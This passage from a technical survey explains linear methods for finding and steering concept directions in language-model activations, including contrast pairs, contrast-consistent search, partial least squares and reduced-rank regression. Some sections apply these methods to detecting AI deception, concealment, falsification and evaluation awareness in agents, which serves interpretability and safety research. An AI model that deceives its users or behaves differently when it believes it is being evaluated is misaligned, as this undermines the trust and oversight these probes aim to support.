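Keeping only the first $m$ principal components limits the error from underestimated variances, as a ridge penalty does, but the cutoff is abrupt. Those components keep their full factor of $1/\gamma_k$ and the rest get zero. If the concept lies among the discarded components, more labelled data will not recover it.

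*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) keeps 150 components and uses labels to pick the single one that best separates two languages, measured by the gap between average scores in standard deviations. In the example, that rule would pick the second component and reach 0.84. It avoids the mistake of picking the component with the largest variance, but it can't combine components, as the discriminant does to gain its last ten points.

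### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in the concept being studied. In a LessWrong post, Fabien of SaferAI isolates gender with "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". We write $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the activations of the two texts in pair $i$, and $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for their difference.

Suppose that each activation is the sum of a topic part, which both members of the pair share, a shift due to the concept, and some noise. Subtraction removes the topic part completely. With unpaired texts, topics cancel only on average. If topic moves activations along some direction with a standard deviation of 5, then two averages of 100 unrelated texts will differ along it by about $5\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.7$ through topic alone, which may be larger than the effect of the concept. (The cancellation is exact only if the concept shifts activations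 by the same amount whatever the topic.)

The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the class means, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes for equally weighted pairs. Matching each positive text with a different negative one would therefore leave the average unchanged. For this method, the whole benefit of using pairs comes from covering the same topics in both classes. The matching does matter for methods that use the spread of the differences, such as PCA.

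### Averaging the differences or taking their first component

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) popularised the second approach in *Representation Engineering*. They typically use 5 to 128 pairs. They take the difference between the two activations in each pair, scale every difference to length one, run PCA on the results, and use the first component as a "reading vector". They use labels to choose its sign. For behaviours such as honesty, where one prompt asks for the behaviour and a reference prompt does not, they also reverse the sign of every second difference.

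The sign reversal is needed because PCA centres its input. For example, two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average difference of (3, 0), which is presumably the concept. Centring subtracts that average and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), at right angles to the concept. Reversing the second difference gives (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Centring then removes the second coordinate instead, and the first component is (1, 0), parallel to the original average.

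In general, the average product of the differences is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i \delta_i^\top = \bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top + \Sigma_\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is their average and $\Sigma_\delta$ their covariance. Ordinary PCA uses only $\Sigma_\delta$, which describes how pairs disagree with one another. With many pairs in arbitrary order, alternating the signs approximately restores the full sum, and the first component then lies close to $\bar\delta$ if the shared shift is large compared with the disagreement.

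Two papers that report "PCA on contrast pairs" may have used different methods, because software differs in whether it keeps the shared shift. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering language models, offers two versions. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which gives $\pm\delta_i/2$ and keeps the shift. The other runs PCA directly on the differences $\delta_i$, and a standard PCA routine will then subtract the shift.

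*HeadEdit* (2026) measured how much of the shared shift the centred version loses, using pairs that contrast desirable and undesirable decisions about calling a tool. The first eight centred components contained 43.0% of the squared length of the mean direction in a Llama model, 62.1% in a Qwen model and 79.6% in a Gemma model. Eight random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would contain about 0.2%, so the variation between pairs lies partly along the shared shift. But the components missed more than half of the shift in the Llama model, and steering worked less well.

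Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for averaging on theoretical grounds. They ask which single vector $v$, added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner in mean squared distance. The answer is the average difference, because

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\delta - \bar\delta\|^2 + \|\bar\delta - v\|^2,$$

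and only the last term depends on $v$. They add that if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the first component is undefined, since the differences have no variance. This second argument applies to centred PCA. With alternating signs, the method of Zou and colleagues would recover the vector's direction perfectly. The first argument holds for any data, but it concerns distances between activations, and a small distance guarantees neither the best detector nor the largest change in what the model writes.

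Im and Li also plotted activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The two classes separated along the mean difference and along a trained classifier's direction, but hardly at all along the paired PCA direction. PCA does better when the pairs differ in little except the concept. In *SwordBench* (2026), which tests image models, PCA on paired differences steered best for watermarks, and ordinary PCA steered best for image corruptions such as blur.

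Careful pairing is essential. By default, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random when they extract a concept, which avoids the need for labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of detection and steering methods, also uses random pairs. But the difference between two independently drawn activations has covariance $2\Sigma$, which has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$. Apart from the effect of scaling each difference to length one, the first principal component of randomly paired differences is therefore the same as that of the original activations, and has the same weaknesses. Zou and colleagues report better results when the texts in a pair differ only in the concept. They also warn that a small fraction of runs perform much worse, when the first component captures a superficial feature of the sample.

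### Contrast-consistent search

Sometimes nobody knows which member of a pair is the positive one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model treats as true. It turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and uses no labels to mark which one is true.

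The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. They then train a linear probe that outputs a probability of truth for each text, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

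averaged over questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final estimate for "Yes" averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first case.

Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues score both readings on the test set and report the better one. This uses a little label information and keeps accuracy from falling below 50%.

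Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and correcting its bias towards one answer. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. This misled only one model, whose direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the method's accuracy on that model held steady, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model that was lying.

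The elaborate loss mattered little, since the first principal component of the centred differences averaged 70.1% with no probe training. Centring removes whatever is constant across pairs. This helps with yes-or-no pairs, where the constant part is the wording and truth switches sides from one question to the next. It hurts when the positive text always comes first, as in honest-or-dishonest pairs, because the constant part is then the concept itself.

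*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even after the wording is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may be something other than knowledge. If every prompt mentions what a particular character believes, the character would agree with only one of the "Yes" and "No" versions, just as only one is true. A probe that tracks the character's opinion can therefore satisfy both parts of the loss as well as one that tracks truth.

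### What pairing cannot remove

Subtraction removes what the two texts in a contrast pair share. Anything that always changes along with the concept remains in the difference, and the data contain no information that could separate it from the concept.

Unintended differences between the two sides of a contrast pair usually come from the instructions. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) build a direction for wellbeing from answers to the same neutral questions under a "sad" and a "happy" system prompt. The sad prompt also asks for subdued wording and forbids exclamation marks, so the direction may track writing style as much as mood. They acknowledge that it could be measuring expressed emotion.

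*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how large such a shared effect can be. It computed mean differences for six concepts, including awareness of being evaluated, and ran PCA on the six vectors. One component explained at least 68% of the variance in every model, and the paper interprets it as a signal that someone has modified the prompt. Probes trained on the same concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in the largest Qwen model. This suggests that the probes did not pick up the shared signal. However, unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so low cosines alone don't show that each probe found its concept.

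Testing on texts without the giveaway wording is more informative. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) averaged 16 activation differences between prompts announcing "a real user" and "an AI evaluator" in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They then used the resulting direction to score ordinary user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, so it had captured more than the word "evaluator". But its AUROC fell below chance at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. User conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style, which could explain some of the separation.

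Researchers can also vary the wording deliberately. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions in which only the framing varies from pair to pair, such as honesty as the model's identity or as its role, and seven control pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive. If the direction changes a lot between framings, or a control pair works equally well, much of the result comes from the wording. Another option is to drop the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives the model scenarios with an incentive to deceive and has a judge model label the replies. The prompt no longer reveals the label, but the honest and deceptive replies no longer come in exact pairs, so the direction can again pick up differences in topic.

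### Scaling the coordinates

Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by ten doesn't change the information in the activations, but it changes most of these directions. The effect is clearest for PCA, because the coordinate's variance rises a hundredfold and the coordinate may then dominate the first component. If a diagonal matrix $D$ rescales the activations, the mean difference becomes $D\Delta\mu$, and scoring the rescaled activations with it is the same as scoring the original ones with $D^2\Delta\mu$. Partial least squares is also affected, because it relies on covariance with the label.

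Rescaling the coordinates by $D$ doesn't change the unpenalised discriminant's scores. Its weights become $D^{-1}\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, and the $D^{-1}$ cancels the rescaling. A ridge penalty breaks this invariance because it penalises weights of the same size equally in every coordinate.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is the most common choice. In the two-feature example, this makes the first principal component an equal mixture of the two standardised coordinates and raises its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.92. The example favours PCA because its coordinates are correlated only through the concept. Coordinates in real activations are also correlated through topic and style, and standardising does not remove those correlations.

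Scaling matters most in models where a few coordinates are very large. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but peak at 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. At layers with such extreme values, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance. Models without extreme values need hundreds of components, so a high share of explained variance may reflect one outlying coordinate. These coordinates also distort comparisons between directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted negation directions in four languages and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 in two Gemma models, but one very large coordinate had substantially inflated this figure. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the similarity by at most 0.002.

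Martorell and Bianchi found that the same problem can ruin a probe. They built directions for four emotional concepts in eight models, from only 20 to 24 questions each, and tested them on separate texts written to express one pole or the other. With the raw mean difference, the separation between poles collapsed or even reversed across whole ranges of layers in the Gemma models, and for one concept in Qwen. They fixed it by dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its average variance within the two poles:

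$$w_j \propto \frac{\Delta\mu_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}_j^+ + \mathrm{Var}_j^-\right)}.$$

All 32 directions then separated the test texts with the correct sign, by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations at the chosen layer. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the layer was chosen using the same texts.

A rough calculation shows why the raw mean difference fails. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and no connection to the concept. With 20 independent responses per pole, its averages for the two poles will differ by about $1{,}000\sqrt{2/20} \approx 316$ by chance. If the concept shifts 100 other coordinates by 1 each, those shifts have a combined length of 10. The mean difference points almost entirely along the irrelevant coordinate, and its sign there is random. Dividing by the variance shrinks that coordinate's weight to about 0.0003.

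The formula is the discriminant with every covariance between different coordinates set to zero. It therefore can't cancel noise shared between coordinates, but only $d$ variances have to be estimated. With 20 responses per pole, each variance estimate has a typical error of about 23% if the activations are roughly Gaussian.

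## Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) uses both the labels, which principal components ignore, and the variation in the activations, which the mean difference ignores. It starts from the mean difference and corrects it one component at a time, moving towards the discriminant direction without inverting a covariance matrix. The econometrician Herman Wold developed the method in the 1960s. Chemists later adopted it for spectra, where measurements outnumber samples, as they do with activations.

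### The algorithm for one label

Take the activation matrix $X$ and the labels $y$, both centred, and choose a number of components $K$. The standard algorithm, which Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, also use, repeats five steps:

1. **Weight.** Compute $w = X^\top y / \|X^\top y\|$. No other unit vector gives scores with a greater covariance with the label.
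2. **Score.** Compute $t = Xw$, which has one number per text.
3. **Loading.** Compute $p = X^\top t/(t^\top t)$. Its $j$-th entry is the average change in coordinate $j$ when the score rises by one.
4. **Label coefficient.** Compute $q = y^\top t/(t^\top t)$, the slope from regressing the label on the score.
5. **Deflation.** Replace $X$ with $X - tp^\top$ and $y$ with $y - qt$, which removes everything the score can predict. Return to the first step for the next component.

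The predicted label is $q_1t_1 + \dots + q_Kt_K$. Every score is a linear function of the original activation, so the sum collapses into a single direction,

$$b = W(P^\top W)^{-1}q,$$

where $W$ and $P$ hold the weights and loadings as columns. A PLS model with ten components therefore scores a new text with one dot product, like any other linear probe.

People sometimes mix up weights and loadings. The weight vector is used to compute the score, and the loading describes how activations change with that score. The two point in different directions when the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances, so a paper that steers with "the PLS direction" should specify which of the two it adds to the activations.

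### The first weight is the mean difference

The product $X^\top y$ is $n$ times the cross-covariance $C$, and for a 0/1 label $C = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu$. The first weight is therefore the mean difference scaled to length one. Class balance affects only the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 with 100 deceptive and 100 honest replies and 0.0475 with 10 and 190, and the scaling removes this factor. Lee and colleagues point out this identity and credit it to a 2003 chemometrics paper by Barker and Rayens.

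Software can obscure the identity because scikit-learn's PLS routine divides each coordinate by its standard deviation by default. "One-component PLS" can therefore refer to two quite different directions, depending on whether the user leaves scaling on. With scaling, the first component is the direction that RAPTOR gives under a heavy penalty, which reaches an AUROC of 0.94 in the two-feature example, compared with 0.81 without scaling.

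### What later components add

After the first deflation, the new weight is proportional to $C$ minus a multiple of the first loading. That loading is proportional to $\Sigma C$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations, so the second weight is a mixture of $C$ and $\Sigma C$. The pattern continues. As Lenartowicz and Plisiecki set out, the first $K$ weights span the same space as

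$$C,\ \Sigma C,\ \Sigma^2 C,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{K-1}C,$$

which mathematicians call a Krylov subspace. Within this space, PLS returns the direction with the smallest squared error on the training labels.

With enough components, the PLS space contains the least-squares direction $\Sigma^{-1}C$. For a 0/1 label, this is the discriminant direction, because $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_W$ differ only by a multiple of $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, which changes only the length of the solution.

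It may seem odd that multiplying by $\Sigma$ could ever give the effect of dividing by it. The two-feature example shows how. There $C = (0.5, 0.25)$ and $\Sigma C = (2.625, 0.375)$, which is longer and leans towards the noisy first coordinate. Subtracting it from a multiple of $C$ therefore takes weight away from that coordinate:

$$5.5\,C - \Sigma C = (0.125,\ 1) \propto (1, 8).$$

This is the discriminant, which earlier appeared as (0.5, 4). (The 5.5 is the sum of the two eigenvalues of $\Sigma$.) Step by step, the algorithm does the following:

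- The first weight is proportional to (2, 1), the mean difference, with an AUROC of 0.81.
- The first loading is proportional to (7, 1), because the score varies mostly with the noisy coordinate.
- The second weight is proportional to (−1, 2), at right angles to the first.
- The combined direction is proportional to (1, 8), with an AUROC of 0.94.

If $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$, then $\Sigma C$ points along $C$ and the second weight is zero. So PLS needs a second component exactly when the mean difference and the discriminant point in different directions.

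In the example, the label depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, yet PLS needs two components to find it. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki point out more generally that later components can improve the predictions without corresponding to separate causes. Needing five components to predict deception therefore doesn't show that there are five kinds of deception.

When coordinates outnumber examples, $n - 1$ components are normally enough to fit the training labels perfectly, whatever the labels are. PLS is useful when it stops well short of that number, so $K$ controls the amount of regularization, as $\lambda$ does in ridge regression.

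### Compared with ridge and principal component regression

Along each eigenvector $v_k$ of $\Sigma$, with variance $\gamma_k$, the least-squares direction has the weight $(v_k \cdot C)/\gamma_k$. Ridge regression, principal component regression and PLS each multiply that weight by a different factor:

- Ridge regression multiplies it by $\gamma_k/(\gamma_k + \lambda)$.
- Principal component regression multiplies it by 1 for the components it keeps and by 0 for the rest.
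- PLS multiplies it by $1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K}(1 - \gamma_k/\theta_j)$, where $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top\Sigma W$, the covariance restricted to the span of the weights.

In the two-feature example, with variances of 5.05 and 0.45 along the eigenvectors, the factors are:

| Method | Factor on the high-variance component | Factor on the low-variance component | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
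| Principal component regression, 1 component | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| PLS, 1 component | 1.12 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Ridge, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Any of the three with no restriction | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

PLS and ridge both give solutions ranging from the mean difference to least squares. Ridge varies continuously between them, while PLS moves in a few discrete steps. Here, PLS goes from 0.81 to 0.94 with no values in between.

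The factor of 1.12 is possible because PLS can enlarge some of the least-squares weights, whereas ridge and principal component regression only shrink them. This does no harm in the example, but it means that PLS with few components doesn't give a conservative estimate of every weight.

For ridge and principal component regression, the factors depend only on the activations and the chosen setting, but for PLS they also depend on the labels, because $\theta_j$ does. PLS therefore uses up the information in a small set of labels with fewer components, and with the same number of components it always fits the training rows at least as closely as principal component regression. This makes the claim that PLS "needs fewer components" partly true by construction, so the claim is informative only when it is about new data.

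### PLS discriminant analysis

PLS discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) is PLS applied to class labels coded as numbers. With two classes, the algorithm is unchanged. To classify examples, the analyst either sets a threshold on the predicted label or fits a small classifier, such as logistic regression, on the $K$ scores.

A threshold of 0.5 works badly when one class is rare. Suppose that 10% of replies are deceptive and the model explains half the variance of the label. The average prediction is then 0.05 for honest replies and 0.55 for deceptive ones, so a threshold of 0.5 misses almost half of the deceptive replies. A threshold at the midpoint, 0.30, would catch far more. A classifier fitted on the scores can have the same problem if its cutoff is 0.5. AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on a single threshold.

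### Orthogonal PLS

A PLS model with several components is hard to interpret, because each score mixes the concept with corrections for noise. Johan Trygg and Svante Wold introduced orthogonal PLS in 2002 to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Compute the first weight $w$ and loading $p$ as usual.
2. Take the part of the loading at right angles to the weight, $w_o \propto p - (w \cdot p)\,w$. This is how the activations vary along with the score in ways that don't separate the class means.
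3. Compute the score $t_o = Xw_o$. It has zero covariance with the label, because $w_o$ is at right angles to $X^\top y$.
4. Subtract from every coordinate the part that $t_o$ predicts, and repeat from the first step as often as needed.
5. Fit one ordinary PLS component to the cleaned activations.

In the earlier example, the first coordinate is the label plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The first weight is (1, 0), and the orthogonal weight is (0, 1), which selects the noise. Both coordinates rise by one when the noise rises by one, so the fourth step subtracts the second coordinate from both. This leaves only the label in the first coordinate, which now separates the classes perfectly, and zero in the second.

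Orthogonal PLS is easier to interpret than ordinary PLS because it gives one axis for the label and a separate list of nuisance directions, which a researcher can inspect for topic or length. But with one label, a model with one predictive and $K - 1$ orthogonal components makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary PLS with $K$ components. The orthogonality also holds only in the training sample, so a nuisance direction may well be related to the concept in new data. Plots of the scores can mislead for the same reason.

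### Numbers in language models

Most published uses of PLS on language models concern numbers. For *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B about six properties, such as birth year, population and latitude, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They took the activation at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers. As the label, they used the number the model gave, whether or not it was right.

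Seven PLS components, out of 5,120 dimensions, explained 91% of the variance in birth years. Two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best fit, whereas regression on principal components needed many more. Elevation fit less well than the other attributes, with at most 43% of its variance explained. Fits to shuffled labels had no predictive power, which suggests that the results were not due to chance.

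They then added each component's direction to the activations. Adding the first component's direction moved the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to as late as 1941, and subtracting it moved the answer to as early as 1619. The rank correlation between the amount added and the answer was lower for the first component (0.91) than for the fifth (0.98), so the component that covaries most with the label need not be the best one for steering. Adding large amounts also produced absurd answers. For example, the answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population.

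El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models use such directions to answer comparisons like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" Five components explained over 80% of the variance in the underlying attributes. Adding the first component to the activation of the second name changed the yes-or-no answers more often than adding a random direction did, at least for birth and death years, but the gap was much smaller for latitude. Their measure counts any changed answer, including changes opposite to the expected one, so it shows that the direction affects the answer but not that the model uses it as a date.

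PLS directions for one attribute also affect others. 峰岸, 高木 and colleagues (2025) studied nine numeric attributes in Llama 3.1 8B in *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用*, a Japanese paper on "scaling vectors" shared across attributes. When birth year, death year or area was left out, PLS models fitted to the other eight attributes could still rank entities by it. Steering with the birth-year direction also changed the death years the model gave. Someone who fits PLS to one safety concept should expect the same problem, and can check whether the direction also predicts related concepts or changes them when used for steering.

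### How labels shape what PLS finds

*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) compares PCA and PLS by projecting the activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto one dimension. Both methods usually put the numbers in the right order. In Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation was 0.97 for PCA and 0.93 for PLS. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.41 for PCA and 0.93 for PLS, though the two results came from different layers.

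PCA and PLS gave different results for the spacing between numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues estimated the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. A factor of 10 means numbers are evenly spaced, as on a ruler, and a factor of 1 means logarithmic spacing. For Llama-2-7B, the factor was 0.83 with PCA and 2.62 with PLS. The researchers conclude that only PCA captures the compression systematically, and that linear probes may overlook it.

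I think the difference comes from the labels. Each label was the number itself, so the largest numbers dominated the covariance, and PLS favoured directions that spread them out. Labelling with the logarithm would probably have given a different result. The PLS direction is also compressed, though less so, since 2.62 is well below 10.

A control experiment replaced the numbers with strings of random letters and gave each string an arbitrary numerical value. PLS still ordered the strings well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93. Longer strings had larger values, so PLS could succeed by tracking length. Similarly, if a deception label correlates with reply length, PLS would produce an equally convincing component that may only track length.

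Labels are unnecessary when the concept already dominates the variance. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied how models track which object is in which box, in texts like "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Plain PCA on the activations of the box names found a direction for the order in which the boxes appeared, and independent component analysis, which also needs no labels, worked too. Moving the activation of Box Z one step along the PCA direction made Llama-2-7B answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and a second step made it answer with the next object, the map. The texts follow a fixed template with seven boxes, so little else varies between the activations, whereas conversations that may contain deception are much less uniform.

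### Wrong answers, hallucinations and refusal

Very few published studies, if any, apply PLS with several components to deception, refusal or harmfulness. One-component PLS is common under another name, difference in means. For instance, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction as the mean difference between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, scaled to length one. This is exactly the first PLS weight vector. Whether a second or third component would improve it is an open question that would take little compute to test.

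The closest evidence comes from factual errors. In their comparison of factual and hallucinated answers, Lee and colleagues also tested PLS-DA, with logistic regression on the scores. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference (one PLS component) | 0.834 |
| PLS-DA, 2 components | 0.910 |
| PLS-DA, 5 components | 0.941 |
| Unsupervised decomposition (SVD), 100 components | 0.929 |
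| Logistic regression on all coordinates, ridge penalty | 0.952 |

The second component alone closes almost two thirds of the gap between the mean difference and the best probe. Five PLS components beat 100 components chosen without labels. But ridge logistic regression still performs better with the full datasets, which have thousands of examples.

PLS-DA with three components beat the full logistic probe with 200 or fewer labeled examples, but lost with 500 or more. Most deception datasets fall in or near the smaller range, so PLS is worth trying on them. The exact crossover probably depends on the logistic probe's penalty, since the best penalty changes with the number of examples.

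These results all come from ready-made pairs of answers. In a small test on answers that a Qwen model wrote itself, the mean difference from the ready-made pairs scored 0.477, no better than chance. Adding more components can't be expected to fix this, because the direction they start from is wrong for the new data.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fitted PLS to correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In all 11 models they tested, AUROC peaked with two to eight components and then fell. GPT-2's AUROC rose from 0.718 with one component to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32. The AUROC of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, varied much less, from 0.927 with one component to 0.951 with three and 0.939 with 32.

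Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is two- to eight-dimensional, but the peak doesn't establish that. PLS can need several components to find a single direction, as the two-feature example shows, and overfitting could explain the later decline. They also say that no individual component has a clear meaning. They rely more on distributed alignment search, which looks for the smallest subspace in which swapping two texts' values changes a prediction. Its results peaked at one to five dimensions in the five models they tried.

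Inside the PLS subspace, comparing a text's distance to the two class means did about as well as a trained probe, and methods that model the covariance added nothing. Cho and colleagues infer that the classes differ only by a shift in the mean, so covariance doesn't matter. That inference needs care because PLS has already used the covariance to build every component after the first. PLS gained 0.057 on average over the raw mean difference, and some of that gain may come from standardising the coordinates.

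PLS did not make the directions generalize across datasets. Five-component PLS models fitted to TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned language models.

### PLS in high dimensions

PLS can also look for directions shared by two large tables, such as activations and a long list of measurements on the same texts, or activations from two models. It takes the leading singular vectors of the cross-covariance between the tables, which are the pairs of directions whose scores covary most. PLS with many concepts at once works the same way. Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, worked out when this succeeds as the number of rows and both numbers of columns grow in proportion.

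In their model, each table is the sum of a few directions shared with the other table, a few directions of its own, and independent noise of equal variance in every column. Let $\beta_p$ and $\beta_q$ be the number of rows divided by the number of columns in each table. A direction stands out from the noise only if its strength exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the largest root of

$$\lambda^3 - (\beta_p\beta_q + \beta_p + \beta_q)\lambda - 2\beta_p\beta_q = 0.$$

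Below the threshold, the estimated direction is asymptotically at right angles to the true one, so it contains no information about it.

For a concrete case, suppose both tables have ten times as many columns as rows, which makes $\tau$ = 0.5. Let a direction's signal be its variance relative to the noise in one column. Their formulas, together with the standard threshold for PCA, then give:

- PLS detects a perfectly shared direction when its signal in each table exceeds about 2.2.
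- PCA on each table separately detects it only above about 3.2.
- PLS also picks up a direction that exists in just one table once its signal exceeds 5.

Léger and Chatelain prove that whenever PCA run separately on each table detects all the shared directions, PLS detects them too, and they stand out more clearly. PLS can also succeed where PCA fails, because the signals in the two tables reinforce each other.

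The last threshold is the worrying one for language models. A direction found in only one table would not affect the cross-covariance if there were no noise, but with noise, a strong one correlates with the other table by chance and produces a component that looks real. Activations contain a few directions with very large variance, so such false components seem likely.

If the scores in the two tables are only partly correlated, partial least squares can return two components for one shared direction, making it look as if there are more concepts than there are. In one simulation, two shared directions gave three components. With several shared directions, the estimates also generally converge to skewed versions of the true directions, and the skew disappears only in special cases or as the signal becomes very strong.

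Léger and Chatelain note that their analysis does not cover PLS with a single label. In that case, the first component is the difference between the class means, and its accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose the activations vary independently with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and the true class means are 2 apart. With 128 examples per class, sampling noise adds a random vector with a squared length of about 64 to the true difference, which has a squared length of 4. The fitted direction has a cosine of only 0.24 with the true one, and its AUROC on new data is 0.63 instead of the ideal 0.92. Accuracy improves smoothly with more examples, without a threshold. It also improves when the activations vary in fewer dimensions, and the same number of examples would give an AUROC of 0.86 with 200 dimensions.

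## Reduced-rank regression and several labels at once

Researchers sometimes have several labels for the same texts, such as grades for deception, harmfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Fitting a separate probe to each label does not use whatever the labels have in common. Reduced-rank regression fits all the labels together, predicting each one from the activations' projections onto the same few directions.

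### Sharing directions between labels

Put the labels in a matrix $Y$ with one row per text and one column per label, $q$ columns in all, and centre both $X$ and $Y$. Reduced-rank regression looks for the $d \times q$ coefficient matrix $B$ that solves

$$\min_B \|Y - XB\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{rank}(B) \le r,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A matrix of rank $r$ factors as $B = UV^\top$, where $U$ holds $r$ directions in activation space and $V$ holds $r$ sets of label weights. The model computes $r$ scores for each text, $XU$, and predicts every label as a weighted sum of those scores. With $r = 1$, the predictions for deception, harmfulness, sycophancy and refusal are all multiples of one number.

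With a single label, such as honest versus deceptive, $B$ has only one column, so its rank can't exceed one and the rank constraint has no effect. Reduced-rank regression is then the same as ordinary least squares, which for a 0/1 label gives the discriminant direction. More generally, the constraint matters only when $r$ is smaller than the number of labels $q$, so with four labels only ranks one to three change the fit.

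Fitting several labels together can help by averaging out errors. Suppose four labels depend on the same direction, of length 1, and each separately fitted probe equals that direction plus a random error of length 1 at right angles to it. Each probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true direction. If the errors are independent, averaging the four probes halves the error and raises the cosine similarity to 0.89. The gain is smaller if one judge model assigned all four labels and its mistakes are correlated across them. If the labels depend on different directions and the rank is too low, the regression fits some labels well and others poorly.

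Some evidence suggests that deception labels share directions. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores of their deception probes and found five clusters. Within one cluster, probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. They suggest that the 16 types of deception they tested reflect a smaller number of directions, although similar prompt wording could also produce correlated scores.

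*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, has labels that would suit a joint fit. It trains separate logistic probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and adds synthetic dialogues because real examples of the last two were scarce. A reduced-rank fit could instead use the falsification examples to help estimate the directions for concealment and equivocation, if the three labels share directions.

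The main practical obstacle is that every text must be labeled for every concept. If a researcher pools a deception dataset with a harmfulness dataset and enters zero for the missing labels, the regression can fit the labels well by learning to tell the datasets apart.

### The solution

Neuroscientists use reduced-rank regression to study how activity in one brain region predicts activity in another. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, give the solution in three steps:

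1. Fit every label by least squares, which gives $B_{\text{LS}} = \Sigma^{-1}C$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $C$ their cross-covariance with the labels.
2. Run PCA on the predictions $XB_{\text{LS}}$ and keep the first $r$ components as the columns of $V_r$. These are the leading eigenvectors of the small $q \times q$ matrix $C^\top\Sigma^{-1}C$.
3. Set $B = B_{\text{LS}}V_rV_r^\top$. The directions in activation space are the columns of $U = B_{\text{LS}}V_r$.

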